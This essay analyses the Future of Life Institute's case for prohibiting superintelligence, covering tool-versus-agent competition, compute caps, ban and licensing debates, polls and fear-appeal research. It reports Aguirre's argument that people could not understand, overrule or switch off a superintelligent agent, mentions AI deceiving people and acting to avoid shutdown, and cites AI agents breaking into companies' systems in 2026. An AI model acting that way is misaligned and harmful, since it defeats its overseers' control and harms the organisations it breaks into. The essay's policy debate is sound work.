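FLI's alternative faces an objection that predates the campaign. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a system that only gives advice will lose to one that acts. An agent gets things done faster because it does not have to wait for a human to approve each step. It also becomes more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, decide how long to think about a problem, run experiments, and look up what it does not know. On this argument, a company that limits itself to tools gives up both speed and quality, and its competitors have reason not to do the same.

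Branwen's tools take no actions, while Aguirre allows a tool to act on its own if it is narrow or weak, so for most purposes the objection doesn't apply to AlphaFold. It applies to systems that are already general and capable, and that are permitted only because they lack autonomy. Aguirre's list of tools includes advanced coding assistants. Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that in 2025 coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became able to complete software tasks that take hours. Companies supplied the extra autonomy because customers wanted it.

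The same has happened in science. Computer scientists had long assumed that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. An internal version of Claude, its general-purpose model, had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. This makes it harder to argue that general, autonomous systems add little to what people and narrower tools can do, though it doesn't prove that mathematicians with good tools could never have found the algorithm.

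The essay's cap on computation has also become less effective. Aguirre suggested a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶. Those models used less than a tenth of the limit, so the cap would not have stopped any of them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. FLI's 2023 FAQ had called computation "a good proxy" for a system's power, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the same week that model size no longer drove most of the progress.

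Kaplan's figures concern training, so they do not show whether Aguirre's separate limit on how fast a model runs would work. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that limiting a company's total supply of it could slow the company down, even if limiting single training runs does not.

A government could set the cap much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training runs of 10²² operations or more, about a week's work for 16 advanced chips, and forbid further training of existing models beyond 10²³. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what a system can do rather than the computation used to train it. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, closing the gap in Aguirre's scheme. But thresholds this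 low would also rule out new versions of the general assistants that Aguirre wants people to have.

The rest of Aguirre's programme does not depend on the cap. Strict liability and advance approval apply to any system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, however little its developer spent on training it. These measures are also his answer to Branwen. If agents outcompete tools in an unregulated market, the law has to make agents more expensive to build than tools.

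Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) questions whether the winner of such a race would gain anything. According to its subtitle, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On this view, a country that builds a superintelligence to defeat its rivals would end up as powerless as they are. Aguirre takes control to mean that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on it, overrule it and switch it off. He thinks they could do none of this reliably with a superintelligence. Trying to control it would put them in a contest with something faster and better at strategy. Even a well-meaning system would think too quickly, and in too complicated a way, for people to supervise it meaningfully. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions.

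The last of those arguments is close to Branwen's, so FLI and Branwen agree about the pressure and differ on whether law can counter it. *Control Inversion* gives companies and governments a selfish reason to stop before superintelligence. It gives them much less reason to stop at today's agents, which bring their owners money and power. Branwen's argument still holds for today's agents, and FLI has to rely on regulation that no major government has adopted.

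### The benefits a prohibition gives up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the future that FLI would postpone. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which could mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. This system has all three properties that Aguirre uses to define AGI. Its autonomy matters to the result because Amodei wants AI to design and direct research, not just analyse data for human scientists.

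FLI's press release for the 2025 statement promises a "pro-human AI renaissance" from tools alone. In his endorsement of Aguirre's essay, Stuart Russell likewise writes that people can get the "enormous benefits" without AGI. Aguirre is more careful and accepts that the greatest medical advances would come later. Society can wait for them, but people who die before then won't benefit, and this is the strongest moral argument on Amodei's side.

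The length of the delay would depend partly on things other than intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues point to clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds a drug. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of executives ignoring such obstacles, which is a little unfair, since he discusses slow experiments and human institutions at some length. But if trials are the main obstacle, reforming them would bring much of the benefit with or without AGI, and forgoing AGI would sacrifice less than he supposes.

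Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to writing the prohibition into law. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and in a debate with Tegmark, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* (2025), Ball said he expects any workable definition to cover systems people would want. He described a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and outdone every human at law and programming. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears.

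He also thinks the statement's conditions are self-defeating, because scientists cannot establish that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he argues, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. According to Mowshowitz, he told critics online that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. He was troubled by the promise to lift the ban after proof of safety.

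Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. Governments could treat AI like medicines and require companies to show independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. A company that could not show that its system would stay under control would not get approval. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. Most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries, and US regulators had refused to approve the drug, which supports his case for requiring approval better than his own account does.

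Ball answered that aviation regulators check many specific things about a plane's parts and the companies that make them, rather than asking manufacturers to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody yet has a list of such checks for superintelligence. He also said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark largely agreed. As a call for licensing, FLI's demand is easier to defend but less dramatic than the word "prohibition" suggests. Ball's worry about monopoly remains, since a licence that only one or two companies can obtain has much the same effect.

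### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute depends on how dangerous AGI is. Ball put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% in the debate, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. Yudkowsky thinks building superhuman AI under present conditions would obviously kill everyone. A prohibition would therefore seem worthwhile to someone who agrees with Yudkowsky, even if it long delayed a cure for cancer, but almost entirely harmful to someone who agrees with Ball. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against Ball's confidence that such problems are remote, but they fall far short of establishing Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

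The sides also disagree about whether people can get the benefits of AGI without building it. AlphaFold is some evidence for FLI's position, and the 3-SAT result is some evidence for Amodei's. But nobody has given narrow or closely supervised systems the money and talent that now go into general agents, so the two approaches can't yet be compared fairly.

The remaining question is whether hope strengthens a warning or softens it. Amodei disagrees with FLI about AGI but agrees that a warning needs hope, writing that fear is "not enough" to motivate people. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, similarly argue that people cannot create a good future "without a vision of what it looks like". Yudkowsky relied on fear, and thought that policymakers would accept a demand as large as his only if they realized that their own children would otherwise die. Bender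 thinks that promises and alarms both distract from the harm that companies are doing now. Researchers can already measure a message's effect on its audience, which they cannot do for the danger of AGI.

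## Evidence on whether the combination persuades

Most of the evidence on FLI's messages comes from polls, and FLI commissioned the most detailed one. A poll can show whether people accept both the institute's hopes and its fears, but not whether hearing both changes anyone's mind. Finding that out requires an experiment, and researchers have run very few on messages about AI.

### Hope and fear in FLI's poll

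The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI published the results on 19 October, three days before the superintelligence statement. The questions covered "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence.

Most respondents accepted both halves of FLI's message. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Every benefit and risk listed won a majority. The six risks of superhuman AI all scored between 61% and 66%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so their order means little, although FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents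 "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons against development.

Bryson Gillette also tested how well respondents knew what AI could already do. About a quarter scored high and 15% scored low.

| View | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 83% | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
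| Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 64% | 72% | 64% | 49% |

The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the dangers FLI describes. This makes it weak evidence that learning about AI leads people to agree with FLI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned away from that view, with 46% supporting unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI.

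Many respondents also supported more than one policy. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73%, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe by 64%, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those views are consistent if a person wants a pause first and slow, regulated development afterward. The AI workers' answers are harder to explain, because heavy regulation was their most popular option even though more than half also supported no restrictions. The poll is good evidence that respondents want caution, but much weaker evidence that they want any particular policy.

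Before answering, respondents read a description of each kind of AI. The description of superhuman AI listed abilities such as solving problems that have stumped humans for centuries. Respondents also read that many researchers think this AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promise "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks". Because every respondent read both the hopeful and the worrying claims, the poll can't show how the combination affected their answers.

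### Where the 95% comes from

In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark appears to have reached that figure by counting all poll respondents as opposed to a race except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible".

Bryson Gillette grouped the answers differently. It classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" because they thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (30%) or that developers should first confirm that it is safe and controllable (about 34%). Another 16% were "ambiguous", and 16% were "bought in", made up of the 5% who wanted the greatest speed and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. About 4% fell into none of these groups. Tegmark's 95% therefore includes everyone except the 5% who wanted the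 greatest speed, even the ambiguous group, the 11% who favored normal business processes and the 4% in no group.

His wording is defensible if a race means going as fast as possible, since very few people chose that. But respondents who were unsure, or content to leave the matter to business, did not reject a race. The better figure for opposition is 64%, a clear majority reported in the same press release. FLI also describes the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo, although the 11% who favoured normal business processes arguably support it too. Bryson Gillette's summary has a similar problem with expert-level AI. It puts the "bought in" group at just under one in ten, but its own table gives 17%.

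According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog, Aguirre later used the same number for a different claim, telling the New Orleans meeting in January 2026 that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported strong regulation and 12% opposed it, so he may have had another source.

### What other polls add

FLI polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, shortly before it launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a "pro-human" approach and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The first option combined human control with privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, so a voter who cared about any of these had a reason to pick it. A separate, more informative question was about prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree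 it is safe, and 69% agreed while 9% disagreed. The difference between this 69% and the earlier 64% doesn't establish a rise in support, because the two polls used different questions and sampled different populations.

An independent poll supports FLI's case for regulation much more than its hopeful message. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 randomly selected adults in March 2026, found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But only 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, while 45% expected the reverse. FLI had asked whether cures would be a good reason to build AI, while Quinnipiac asked what people thought would happen. Many Americans may therefore like the idea of the cures FLI describes but doubt that AI will deliver them.

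Quinnipiac also found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose even more, from 56% in 2025 to 70% a year later. FLI published the superintelligence statement between the two polls, but its advertisements had been running for only six weeks, in five states, when the second poll took place.

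Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* in October 2025, just after FLI's poll. Nearly half thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and about a quarter thought it very or extremely beneficial. Yet only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 36% agreed that the benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. A campaign that rejected all AI would start with a smaller audience than one that, like FLI's, accepts some AI.

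Poll results also depend on wording. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities repeated a YouGov question about the pause letter. Its version said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and it added the view of others who disagreed. Support for a pause was 51%, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's versions. Opposition was 25%, so supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. FLI's figures could easily be several points too high and still show majorities.

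### Experiments on fear and hope

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Most research on fear appeals is about health. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about alcohol, sets out one of the leading theories, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people frightened by a threat want the fear to stop. If they see a remedy that works and that they can carry out, they deal with the danger. Otherwise they may deal with the fear instead, by dismissing the message. Campaigners therefore add an efficacy message, telling people that a remedy exists and that they can help bring it about.

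In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and worked better with an efficacy message, which tells people that they can take the recommended action or that it will help. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. However, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics argue that frightening messages make people defensive and rarely work.

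Even if efficacy messages help FLI, the effect is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* bases the conclusion in its title on 30 meta-analyses, including comparisons of messages that make a remedy look more or less effective, and messages that make people feel more or less able to use it. Changing behaviour is harder still. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. FLI needs people to call a legislator or change their vote, so an effect on attitudes alone would not be enough.

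This research also covers only part of what FLI does. A prohibition is a remedy, and a petition gives people a way to help bring it about, but the health and prosperity promised from Tool AI are benefits that people keep if they accept the remedy. The closest studies compare messages about the gains from following advice with messages about the losses from ignoring it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about gains were more persuasive for disease prevention. But O'Keefe and Jensen, who conducted that meta-analysis, found a tiny difference, a correlation of about 0.03, and attributed it mostly to messages about dental hygiene. These studies also compare gains with losses, whereas FLI uses both at once.

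The best experiments on AI itself are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence against such distraction in individuals, but notes that warnings could still influence what institutions fund, study and regulate. The result is encouraging for FLI because it suggests that the 2026 declaration can warn about both superintelligence and children's chatbots without concern about one reducing concern about the other.

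Hoes and Gilardi showed the hopeful headlines and the warnings to separate groups, so they did not test the combination. The experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did not test it either. It gave AI experts either one of three warnings or an article that did not mention existential risk.

No published experiment appears to test FLI's combination directly. In a good one, some people would read a warning alone, others would read the same warning with the promise of Tool AI, a remedy, or both, and a control group would read nothing. Researchers would check some weeks later whether anyone had taken any action. The experiment could also test the worry FLI expressed in 2022, that vivid warnings turn people against a technology altogether.

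### The 2026 campaign

Meanwhile, FLI has taken its message to voters. On 9 February, Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute could spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

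The two 60-second advertisements are gentle. "Hands" shows farmers and carpenters at work while the narrator says that tools have always made people more capable without replacing them. Combs reports in *'Protect what's human'* that it ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". In "Wisdom", the narrator wonders whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves.

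The advertisements are warm but contain little about a better future with AI. Neither narrator promises a cure or new prosperity, and the good life on screen is one that many viewers already have. Aguirre was much more alarmed when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine. He compared the threat to a freight train and gave the country "a year or two" to get a grip on it, though he also said he enjoyed using some AI systems. FLI's online appeal, *Protect what's human*, closely follows the fear-appeal formula, with a warning about uncontrollable systems designed to replace people and then the line "You have the power to do something about it."

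FLI could have measured the effect by polling the five states and similar ones before and after the advertisements ran, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. The industry was also advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes plans for a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state rules, alongside tens of millions of dollars from an allied political fund for the midterm elections.

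FLI's largest event of the year was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage. It took place on Tuesday 15 September, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) and *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (CBS News, 2026). *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) gives the attendance as "several hundred", citing The New York Times.

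FLI's website lists the assembly under both "Futures" and "Communications", and the organisers wrote of charting "a pro-human future with AI". The speeches that reporters covered were mainly warnings. Sanders spoke of tens of millions of lost jobs and wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. Curi observes that the speakers agreed that AI needs stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. This lack of agreement is a weakness if fear appeals depend on a clear remedy.

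Some politicians did back limits on AI that month, but it is hard to credit the assembly with much of this. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, but Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence before it. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer, and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) also cites warnings from AI insiders, worry about data centres, and calls for a slowdown from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those calls came only days before the assembly, from people with far more power to slow AI down than FLI has. Meanwhile, Donald Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated, and House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he feared losing to China.

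The same problem affects FLI's reading of the midterm elections. In a statement on 5 November, *The pro-human movement is winning*, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), said that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money. Kleinman named no candidate and cited no result or exit poll. Even if the pattern is real, voters may have had reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as their power bills. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs.

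Only 13 of the statement's 91 words describe a benefit, tools that "improve people's lives and support human flourishing". Kleinman mentions these tools to complain that companies are building other things. The claim to be winning offers supporters a different kind of hope, that their efforts work.

Two weeks later, FLI promoted *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a text with no hope in it that was timed to Anthropic's public share offering. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. It calls on readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

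Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI's chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, signed the statement, but it does not seem to be FLI's own. The statement's website names no organiser, and the contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose director also signed. FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) even quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" that is missing from the published text, perhaps from an earlier draft. The statement proposes no remedy, but on the FLI page Aguirre says Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improving AI and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

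The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism. The two are unlikely to agree on what a good future with AI would be, but signing did not require them to.
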